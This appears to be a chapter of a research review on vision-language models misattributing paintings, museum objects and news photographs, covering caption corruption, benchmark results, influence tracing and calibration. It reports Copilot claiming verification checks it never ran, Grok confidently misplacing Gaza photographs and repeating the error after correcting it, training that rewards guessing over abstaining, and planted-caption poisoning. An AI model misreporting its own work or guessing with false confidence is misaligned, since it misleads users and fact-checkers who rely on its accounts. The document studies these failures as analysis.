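Two experiments used models that take pictures as input. For *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024) started with 213,000 long image captions. To corrupt a caption, they hid each word with a probability of one half and had a language model fill the gaps without seeing the picture. In one caption, a woman's laptop became a book and her black headband became white. The result read well but described things that were not in the picture.

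The researchers first trained a model on 1.23 million samples from other sources, then trained copies of it on the long captions with different amounts of corruption. Corrupting a small part of the captions made the models significantly worse at detailed descriptions, the kind of task the captions trained, but left their answers to short and multiple-choice questions relatively intact. Someone who tested such a model only with multiple-choice questions could easily miss the damage.

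Gou and colleagues found a similar pattern with false answers to questions about pictures. They used a language model to write them, for example by changing the number of giraffes from three to two. After training on 100,000 examples, 60 per cent of them false, a model's average score on 11 standard tests fell from 61.7 to 39.1. Switching off the 1.4 per cent of its parameters most closely tied to the false examples brought the score back up to 57.1. A model trained on only the 40,000 correct examples scored 59.3.

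They concluded that the false examples had mainly taught the model to give wrong answers and had not destroyed its ability to give right ones. This makes sense for giraffes, because the model had learned from other data to recognise and count animals and could still detect three of them. A false attribution may be harder to undo. If a portrait appears in the training data only with the wrong name, the model has never learned the right one, and removing the false association would leave it with no name or a guess based on style.

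Neither experiment tested false attributions, because the errors concerned visible details such as objects, colours and numbers. A more direct experiment would replace correct painters' names with plausible wrong ones in a controlled number of captions, train a model on them, and then ask it who made each picture.

### How often a name has to appear

A false name can affect a model only if the model learns it. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) measured how many captioned photographs a contrastive model needs to connect a face with a name. The researchers added photographs of 100 actors, with captions that named them, to Conceptual Captions, a dataset whose captions contain almost no names. They trained separate models with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 photographs of each actor.

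To test a model, the researchers showed it 30 photographs of an actor and asked it to choose from 1,000 names. They repeated the test with 21 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and counted the actor as recognised if, with at least one phrase, the model chose the correct name for more photographs than any other name. By this generous standard, one model recognised 24.9 per cent of the actors after training on a single captioned photograph of each, and about two thirds after training on ten. With 75 photographs of each actor, all the models recognised more than 95 per cent. They rarely chose the right name for actors whose photographs were not in the training data, so lucky guesses explain little of their success.

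A bigger model trained on 400 million pairs from LAION recognised about three in five people who appeared with their names 25 to 50 times. That training set is more than 140 times as large as Conceptual Captions, but a similar result needed only a few times as many photographs of each person. The captions in these tests contained the actors' real names, but the contrastive loss treats false names in the same way, so a similar number of photographs of a person with the same wrong name would probably teach a model that name.

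Drawing a person or a style seems to take more examples than choosing a name from a list. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needed before its pictures clearly resembled the requested person or artist's style. The estimates were 112 to 241 images for an artist's style and 234 to 527 for a face. Retraining the model with different numbers of images would have cost too much, so the researchers compared names that were rare or common in its training set.

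Counting names in captions can be misleading. When Verma and colleagues checked images with recognition software, they found that the person or style named in the caption appeared in only 60 per cent of them on average. The other captions aren't necessarily false. For example, a caption can correctly mention Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, on a picture that doesn't show her. Training still associates her name with that picture, so a model can learn a false association even when the caption is accurate.

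Group photographs cause a related problem. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 of the training images but was alone in only six. Stable Diffusion's pictures of her were poor likenesses, perhaps because her name could have referred to any of the faces. An archive caption that lists everyone in a group photograph could be just as hard to learn from.

Different spellings can make a name look rarer than it is. The training set had 172 images for "Thandiwe Newton" but 12,177 for "Thandie Newton", the same actor, and the model treated the two spellings as almost identical. Wautier's name has also varied, such as "N. Woutiers" in the archduke's inventory, so counting only one spelling would underestimate how often the name appeared in a model's training data.

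A model's progress slows after the first few examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that models need exponentially more examples of something to keep improving by the same amount. If going from 10 to 100 examples raised accuracy by ten percentage points, the next ten points would take raising the total to about 1,000.

Research on text shows that models can fail to learn rare names at all. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that language models given additional training on updated facts learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned people, places and organisations, and never learned some of them. The models learned facts about frequently mentioned ones but partly forgot them as training continued. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that language models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone does not determine what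 they learn, possibly because when a fact appears in training and how the text refers to its subject also matter.

Generative training puts many true attributions at a disadvantage, because people often misattribute a picture to someone more famous than its maker. A model may have trained on Rubens's name thousands of times before it reaches a caption for Wautier's *The Triumph of Bacchus*. If Wautier's name appears in only a few captions, the model could fail to learn it even from the correct ones.

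## How often models misattribute pictures, and whether captions are the cause

Models often give a picture the wrong maker, place or date. Researchers have measured this by comparing models' answers about paintings, museum objects and news photographs with published records. They did not examine the captions the models learned from, so their error rates combine errors learned from wrong captions with errors from all other causes.

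### Yes-or-no questions about painters

In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 39,530 paintings by 128 artists from WikiArt, an online collection of art images. The models were GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 12B from Google, Llama 3.2 11B from Meta, Phi-4 5.6B from Microsoft, Qwen2.5-VL 7B from Alibaba and Pixtral 12B from Mistral.

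They asked each model two questions about every painting. The first was whether it was "a real painting from" the artist WikiArt named, and the second was the same question about a different artist, picked at random from the remaining 127. The models could answer only yes or no, and the right answers were yes to the first and no to the second.

A model that guesses will be right about half the time. Fu and colleagues therefore converted the percentage of correct answers to each question into a score:

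C = (percentage correct − 50) / 50

The score is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if none are. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the two questions. A model that always answers yes scores 1 on the first question and −1 on the second, so its overall score is 0. A model that always answers no also scores 0 overall.

Two of the six models leaned towards these extremes. GPT-4.1-mini denied almost every attribution, including correct ones, while Pixtral usually accepted whatever name the question offered. Fu and colleagues consider Pixtral's behaviour more dangerous because it confirms a user's mistake. Gemma and Llama did best, scoring above 0.4 on both questions, which means that more than 70 per cent of their answers to each were correct.

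Scores also differed greatly between artists. The models averaged over 0.8 for the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Kuniyoshi but almost 0 for M.C. Escher. Van Gogh and Dalí were among the ten artists with the lowest scores, and none of the models classified the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo.

All six models had probably learned who painted the *Mona Lisa*. They may have answered no because the question included the word "real" and a digital image of a painting is a reproduction. The results for Escher also suggest a tendency to answer no. When Fu and colleagues repeated the questions with AI-generated imitations, for which no was always the right answer, Escher went from the lowest score to the highest for one of the image generators.

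The wrong artist in the second question was chosen at random, which made the question fairly easy. Rejecting Fra Angelico as the maker of an Escher print takes much less knowledge than telling Picasso from Georges Braque, who painted similar Cubist pictures. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the test also can't show which artist a model would have named by itself, or whether it repeats a particular false attribution. Fu and colleagues recommend open questions and comparisons between similar artists.

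### Filling in a museum's record

Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum and the Getty and asked open questions about each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker. The objects were ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture from Europe, the Americas, East Asia and the ancient Mediterranean.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared the answers with the museums' records and accepted any that meant broadly the same thing. In a trial, its decisions matched those of human reviewers for 89 per cent of fields.

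| Model | Average score over the five fields | All five fields right | Maker right | Uncertain answer where the record was empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 46.6% | 5.9% | 34.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 42.3% | 5.6% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 49.8% | 7.0% | 40.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.2% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.2% | 4.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41.5% | 5.8% | 41.0% | 65.5% |
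| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.6% | 7.6% | 36.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.9% | 7.9% | 39.1% | 61.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1% | 7.4% | 42.4% | 68.2% |

On average, the models got 36 to 50 per cent of the fields right, but they got all five fields right for only 2 to 8 per cent of the objects. Titles partly explain the low share of completely correct answers, because a model can describe a bowl well without using the museum's name for it. If titles don't count, that share rises from 6.0 to 13.3 per cent across all the models.

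Even so, the models got all five fields right more often than the 0.6 to 3.1 per cent expected if their correct answers had fallen on objects at random. They seem to know a few objects well and only parts of the record for most of the others.

The scores for naming the maker are inflated. The museum lists the maker as unknown in 201 of the 750 records and leaves the field empty in another 126. The judge accepted "unknown" in both cases, so a model that gave this answer for every object would have scored 43.6 per cent, more than any of the nine models did. For the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini was right 15.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 13.5 per cent. When Jiang and colleagues gave these two models the object's title and museum but no photograph, the figures fell to 1.2 and 2.4 per cent.

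Of the 2,385 correct answers for the maker, including correct answers of "unknown", 83.5 per cent came with an error in at least one other field. For example, Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a compote (a serving dish), but described the dish as European and placed its origin in France or Germany.

Where the museum had left a field empty, the models gave a suitably uncertain answer 65 per cent of the time. They had been instructed to mark doubtful answers with words such as "possibly", so they might hedge less when an ordinary user just asks who made something. But some of the other 35 per cent of answers may have been correct. A museum can leave out a place of origin that specialists know, and the judge would still have rejected a definite answer.

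The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, is a small version of a 2026 model. No published attribution test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is probably *EduArt* (2026), which tested leading models on art-history questions from teaching materials. Their average scores ranged from 29.1 to 82.8 per cent. Some models that scored above 94 per cent on multiple-choice questions scored below 25 per cent when they had to complete a text and below 10 per cent when they had to find errors in a text. A high score on one kind of question therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will answer "Who painted this?"

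Accuracy also depends on which pictures are tested. When a model in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) named an artist unprompted while describing an artwork, the name was right about 82 per cent of the time. This is far higher than the rates for named makers in *Pothen*, but the model could leave out artists it could not identify, and *Pothen* includes obscure objects such as butter dishes and andirons.

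### News photographs

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten photographs by professional photojournalists (CJR, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, 2025). The chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking). The researchers asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when.

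Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 per cent, had the place, date and photographer right. The chatbots did best on places and worst on photographers. GPT-5 gave a fully correct answer just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot gave 40 of the 280 answers, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 fully correct ones, and the other six chatbots gave about three between them.

A fact-checker could have found the right answer fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which turns a picture's colours and shapes into a digital fingerprint and looks for copies. The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for those words. For example, ChatGPT o4-mini-high identified a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco as one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, and a phrase like "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits photographs of both.

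Another photograph showed people walking through floods in Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity correctly identified it from clues such as a Spanish number plate and the muddy brown water. Grok detected many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach" and placed the scene in Venice, Italy.

Given a photograph of the earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot even listed checks it had not run, including a search of copyright records, and named John Smith as the photographer and Moscow as the location.

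Similar mistakes have spread on social media. On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City for AFP. When users of X asked Grok about the picture, it misidentified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that people then accused a French politician of spreading disinformation for posting the photograph.

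Grok eventually posted a correction but repeated the false answer the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's own articles.

Grok made the same kind of mistake with other pictures from Gaza. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* (Atkinson, 2025) describes an Associated Press photograph from July 2025 that Grok dated to 2016 and placed in Yemen. DW found that Grok identified a girl begging for food in Gaza as a girl in Iraq in 2014. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* appears to concern the same image, which Grok credited to a named Reuters photographer and gave an exact date. Grok also told a user that the account posting the picture was spreading a misattribution.

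Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a longer test and published the results in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question about each false claim they were checking. They asked once before publishing their article on it and again afterwards.

In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, 33 of them before publication. About ten of the 33 gave genuine footage the wrong place, date or event. For instance, Grok and ChatGPT identified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. In most of the others, the chatbots accepted AI-generated or edited pictures as real. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

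OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an interface for software developers, which differs from the ChatGPT that most people use, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. X did not reply.

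Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that the answers Full Fact received were right. The objection about links also suggests another source for some errors. If a post wrongly said that a video showed a protest in Albania, a chatbot could have repeated that caption without having learned it in training.

Assistants still differ in how they handle doubtful pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic in September 2026. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that it did not have enough evidence.

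### Errors that need no false caption

The photograph of Mariam Dawwas was only days old when Grok placed it in Yemen. Grok could not have learned to link it to Amal Hussain from a false caption unless someone had retrained the model that week. More likely, Grok matched the new picture to true information about Hussain, a different child who looked similar. The same reasoning applies to several of the Tow Center's photographs, which were taken in 2025, probably after the chatbots had finished most of their training.

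Fu and colleagues' imitations provide stronger evidence that resemblance can be enough to cause misattribution without a false caption. A model wrote a description of each of the 39,530 paintings, and three image generators used the descriptions to produce pictures in the original artists' styles. With pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, all the models except GPT-4.1-mini were much more likely to accept the imitated artist's name than a random one. These pictures were new, so the models could not have learned a false caption for them. A few may have closely resembled famous originals, since Stable Diffusion tended to add the swirls of *The Starry Night* to the skies when it imitated other Van Gogh paintings.

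Models make similar mistakes with real paintings. In *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (2024), the contrastive model CLIP attributed nine of Picasso's paintings to Braque. Another model, OpenFlamingo, answered "Rembrandt" for 10.7 per cent of the paintings in one collection, which suggests that it defaults to a famous name.

The model in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* gave the right artist 82 per cent of the time but the right title only about 28 per cent. It sometimes gave the title of a different work by the same painter. A model that had learned the picture's caption would probably give both correctly, whereas one that recognised only the style could identify the artist but not reliably the title.

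Many of the errors that *Pothen* reports also follow an object's style. GPT-4.1-mini attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. The Union Porcelain Works made a butter pat, a small individual butter dish, in the United States in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini described it as French, Qwen-VL-Max as Japanese and Pixtral as Chinese. If one false caption had spread across the web and into all three training sets, the models would be more likely to agree.

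In a separate check, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether it could identify the specific object in each of the 750 photographs. It claimed to recognise 16, and they could confirm only three of those. Because the model recognised so few objects, it is unlikely to be repeating the individual captions of most of them, although a caption can influence a model that cannot identify the object it belongs to.

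Uneven training data can cause errors even when every caption is right. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test misidentified Pope Leo XIV, usually as Pope Francis. CJR suggests this may be because far more pictures of earlier popes were available.

Models can also fail to use what they have taken in from a picture. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal numbers contained the evidence for the right answer when it answered wrongly. They used more than 6,000 images and asked about visible properties such as colour, material and shape. They estimate that the evidence was present for 84.4 per cent of the errors by LLaVA-1.6 7B and 70.0 per cent of those by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with cautious lower limits of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent.

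These figures do not apply to attributions, because a picture shows an object's colour but usually not its maker's name. They do show that a model's wrong answer does not always reflect what it has learned.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated failures to recognise a picture's subject from failures to give a fact about it. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. For each picture, a model first had to accept the subject's correct name and reject three wrong names of the same type. If it passed but then answered the factual question wrongly, the researchers asked again with the name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

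| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reliably recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

The ranges cover Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The most common failure was usually a missing or wrong fact about a subject the model had recognised. The questions were harder than average because the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer without the picture.

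A false caption could matter most in the bottom row, but the test cannot detect its effect. Even with the artist's name included, a model would answer wrongly whether it had never learned the artist's birth year or had learned the wrong year from a caption. Vo and colleagues warn that their categories describe how a model behaves under these tests and do not establish the cause of an error.

### Wrong answers in the reference records

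These tests can miss inherited errors if the catalogue used to mark the answers contains the same errors. Suppose a museum's records name the wrong maker for 40 of 1,000 paintings, and researchers use the records as the correct answers. A model that has learned all 1,000 records will score 100 per cent, because its 40 inherited errors count as correct. A model that names the true maker of every painting will score only 96 per cent.

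Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that museum records can contain uncertain attributions and that a model's agreement with a record "may reproduce its assumptions". The three people who checked the judge's decisions had no specialist knowledge of the objects, so they too could only compare answers with the catalogue. The WikiArt labels that Fu and colleagues used could contain similar mistakes.

### Tracing an answer to a caption

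Researchers would need to know what was in a model's training data to show that a caption caused a wrong answer. They can't do this for most commercial models, because the developers don't publish that data. Models trained on LAION's public datasets are easier to study, and researchers have found links between captions and behaviour in some of them.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that 54.6 per cent of the images it examined in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, contained visible text. Around 15 per cent of the words in the captions appeared in the picture, or 30 per cent counting near matches. The study argues that such captions teach contrastive models to match written words instead of what a picture shows.

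*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) examined OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Groups of concepts that appeared more often in the captions were generally easier for the models to recognise. Both studies connect captions with a model's behaviour across many pictures, but neither traces an individual false name from a caption to a model's answer.

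A more direct method estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, applied it to two small vision-language models, Qwen3-VL 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The basic formula is

influence = −g*ᵀ C⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ describes how changing each of the model's parameters would affect its loss on training example i, and g* describes the same for the answer under investigation. C adjusts for how sharply the loss changes in different directions. If training on example i would make the answer more likely, gᵢ and g* point in similar directions, and the influence is negative because the loss on the answer falls.

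For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the method picked out training pictures of cough medicine and similar containers. When Yao and colleagues removed the image and kept the text, the ranking of influential examples changed drastically, and in many cases nearly reversed. An investigation of a false attribution would therefore have to include the picture.

Their method also divides the influence among features inside the model. To test whether those features mattered, they removed the 256 most influential ones, which changed 38.3 per cent of Gemma's answers on one set of questions. Removing the 256 most active features instead changed 8.3 per cent.

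However, Yao and colleagues traced answers only to the examples they had used for additional training. A false attribution from the web would usually be in the much larger original training set. Their results also only approximate what would happen if someone retrained the model without a given example, and they leave better checks against actual retraining to future work.

No published study appears to have traced a model's false attribution to a particular caption. Carlini and Terzis showed that three planted captions can change a model's label for a picture, so false captions can cause this kind of error. It is unknown how many of the wrong answers in ordinary use come from such captions.

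### A test for inherited errors

Pictures whose attribution has been changed would make a good test, because researchers know in advance which false name a model would repeat if it had learned the error from old captions. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose researchers find 200 paintings that experts have reattributed but whose captions in a public training set still give the old attribution. They ask a model trained on that set who painted each one, with web search switched off. The model gives 80 wrong answers, and 36 of them repeat the old attribution.

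The model might have reached the same names by looking at the paintings, so that evidence doesn't prove the captions are the cause. Experts often made the original misattribution because the picture resembled the other artist's work. Wautier's *Triumph of Bacchus* was once attributed to the "School of Rubens", and a model that had never seen a caption for it could still guess Rubens.

The researchers therefore need control pictures. For the *Bacchus*, these could be other large Flemish mythological scenes from the same period, by artists of similar fame, that no caption has credited to Rubens. If 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers about such controls give the name in question, resemblance and guessing should produce 4 repeats among the 80 wrong answers. The other 32 repeats, or 40 per cent of the wrong answers, would be the estimate of inherited errors.

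The 95 per cent interval for 36 out of 80 is about 35 to 56 per cent, or 28 to 45 answers. Even the lower end is far above the 4 predicted from the controls, though that prediction would also have some uncertainty.

The controls must match in style because unrelated pictures would make the captions look guilty whatever the model was doing. Suppose the model has learned nothing from the old captions and goes entirely by appearance. It will then name Rubens about as often for the matching Flemish scenes as for the *Bacchus*. But if the controls are Japanese prints and Impressionist landscapes, it will hardly ever name Rubens for them:

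| How the model arrives at the old name | Controls | Repeats found | Repeats predicted | Apparent inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from captions | Same style | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| Only from appearance | Same style | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Only from appearance | Unrelated styles | 36 | 1 | 35 |

In the last case, the researchers would blame captions for 35 errors that captions had not caused.

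Matching the style may still not be enough. Experts once mistook the *Bacchus* for a work from Rubens's circle but did not make that mistake with the controls, so it may look more like a Rubens than the controls do. To test this, the researchers could collect other paintings that experts had misattributed, but whose old attributions appear only in printed catalogues and never in the training data. If the model gives the old attributions as often for these paintings as for those with false captions, appearance is the likely cause. If it gives them mainly for the paintings with false captions, the captions are the more likely cause.

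Researchers would also have to rule out other ways the model could have got the name. It could read the name in the picture, like the "Artemisia" on the column in the 1905 photograph of the Spencer portrait, so they should cover any legible names and signatures. It could also have learned the name from a book, so they should ask about the painting without showing it. If the model names Gentileschi when asked who painted the self-portrait owned by Earl Spencer, its error may come from text alone, but a correct answer to "Which self-portrait did Sparrow credit to Gentileschi?" would prove little.

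The most convincing test would be to train two models on data that differs only in whether the captions have the old names or the corrected ones. If the first model repeats 36 old names and the second only about 4, the captions caused the difference. This would be very expensive for a leading commercial model, but Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on about 3 million image-caption pairs each, so a test on that scale is feasible. The test would need a dataset that keeps artists' names, which Conceptual Captions does not, and enough copies of each painting for the models to learn who made it.

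Such a result would still apply only to pictures with a rejected name in their captions. If few of the pictures people ask about have such captions, inherited errors could cause 40 per cent of the wrong answers in the test but a much smaller share of wrong answers overall.

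## Why the wrong answer sounds certain

In the earlier example of a portrait with 18 captions that name a painter, 14 give the false name and four the true one, but none expresses any doubt. Websites and databases often drop the cataloguer's qualifier, such as "possibly by" or "attributed to". A model trained to predict such captions therefore sees few examples of these phrases and learns to name a painter without them.

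### From a probability to a name

A model that fitted those 18 captions perfectly would give the false name a probability of 78 per cent. Decoding, the method that turns probabilities into words, also affects what the user reads. The simplest method always picks the most probable token, so the user gets the false name every time.

Other methods pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, often after a temperature setting, T, has exaggerated the differences. With two possible names, and a probability q for the false one, the chance that the answer contains the false name is

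q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

| Captions with the false and the true name | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Always the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 78% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 13 and 5 | 72% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 and 10 | 44% | 39% | 29% | 0% |

Correcting one false caption lowers the probability the model assigns to the wrong name by almost six percentage points, but at a temperature of 0.25 the share of answers giving that name falls by little more than one point. Even at a temperature of 1, where 22 per cent of answers give the true name, each answer is an unhedged sentence, so someone who asks once sees only one of the names.

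### Training that rewards an answer

Before developers turn a model into an assistant, its probabilities are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the next-word loss. If a model's higher probabilities were too high on average, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so training tends to make that change. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that score highly.

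Kalai and colleagues argue mainly that the way people score answers rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

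In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way to reduce guessing on 4,326 short factual questions without pictures. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are differences between published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

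| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about a third of Claude's wrong answers and two thirds of the other models'. But every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

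Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. If it loses 9 points, the threshold is 90 per cent. At both penalties, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

It is unclear how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but does not separate them empirically. The 2026 paper presents its own experiments as a complement to that work, not a correction. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that behaves well when told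 the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

Training penalties can also be too harsh. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a severe penalty made a model abstain on every question. It also describes one in which reinforcement learning made models refuse unanswerable maths problems less often. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on them restored the refusals.

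A more basic limitation for false captions is that the mathematical argument in both papers assumes the training data contain no errors. The 2025 paper classes errors copied from training data as "garbage in, garbage out" and doesn't treat them formally, though it notes that later training reduces some of them, such as conspiracy theories. Developers can't use that training to correct a misattribution that nobody has noticed.

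A penalty for wrong answers would not necessarily stop the model from repeating a false name. If the model assigned the false name a probability of 78 per cent and the penalty were 3 points, answering would gain 0.11 points on average, so the model should still give the false name. With a penalty of 9 points, it should abstain. If all 18 captions had the false name, the model's probability would be close to 100 per cent and neither penalty would make it abstain.

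### Calibrated to the records

Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, and the records for 30 of them are false. A model repeats the record for 90 per cent of the pictures, whether the record is true or false, and states 90 per cent confidence in every answer. All its other answers are wrong.

| Answers scored against | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records | 900 | 90% | 90% |
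| The truth | 873 | 87.3% | 90% |
| The truth, for the 30 pictures with false records | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated when scored against the records. But 27 of the 900 answers scored as correct repeat errors in those records, and the model is as confident in those 27 as in its other answers.

Even a tester who had the true answers could miss the problem. If the tester checked 300 pictures and 262 answers were right, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy would be about 83 to 91 per cent, which includes the model's stated confidence of 90 per cent. With a larger sample, the tester could detect the gap and lower the model's confidence to 87.3 per cent on every answer. That would make the model calibrated against the truth on average, but it would not identify any of the 27 errors.

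A model can sound certain of a wrong answer because its confidence can reflect how far its sources agree, and sources can agree on a mistake. A model trained only on the books that printed Louis Legendre's portrait as the mathematician's would have had no conflicting captions to lower its confidence. Captions for the looted portrait found in Argentina name two painters, so a model might be less confident in attributing it to Ceruti, even though the evidence for that attribution is much stronger.

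A theory of hallucination that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 has the same gap. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the collection of documents that the training data come from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's errors doesn't count as a hallucination.

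### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Two common ways to find out how confident a model is are to ask it for a number and to look at the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares them using 100 photographs of food, with four possible dishes for each. Two small models, Qwen2-VL 2B and SmolVLM, gave a total of 3,800 answers about the original photographs and versions with problems such as blur, glare and poor light.

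Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 per cent throughout. On the darkest photographs its accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent, slightly below chance, while its stated confidence was still 87 per cent. SmolVLM usually named the dish without stating a confidence level.

Qwen2-VL's token probabilities were more useful than its stated confidence. Ferdous measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would be 50 per cent. In the photographs with the strongest glare, the figure was 69 per cent for stated confidence and 91 per cent for token probabilities. The gap was even larger for the original photographs (49 and 92 per cent), but that comparison depends on the only one the model got wrong. In the darkest photographs, neither measure was much better than chance.

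Token probabilities aren't a reliable measure of confidence for every model. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an average confidence of 99.9 per cent on 2,000 questions about pictures but answered only 55.6 per cent correctly. The paper warns that part of this gap may come from how it combined the token probabilities of very short answers.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its answer. Qwen3-VL 4B worked through maths problems with pictures and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers swapped its final answer for a different one, the rating hardly changed in 58 to 72 per cent of comparisons. They repeated the test on a version that *VL-Calibration* (2026) had trained to give separate confidence ratings for what it saw and how it reasoned.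 Those ratings hardly changed in 78 to 89 per cent of comparisons, although the training had improved the model's calibration by the usual measures.

A model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the particular answer. On maths problems, Qwen3-VL's confidence moved by no more than two percentage points in 78.5 per cent of the places where it had written something like "wait" or "let me recheck". If attributions work like these problems, a model that states 90 per cent confidence in an attribution to Gentileschi might give a similar figure for one to Wautier.

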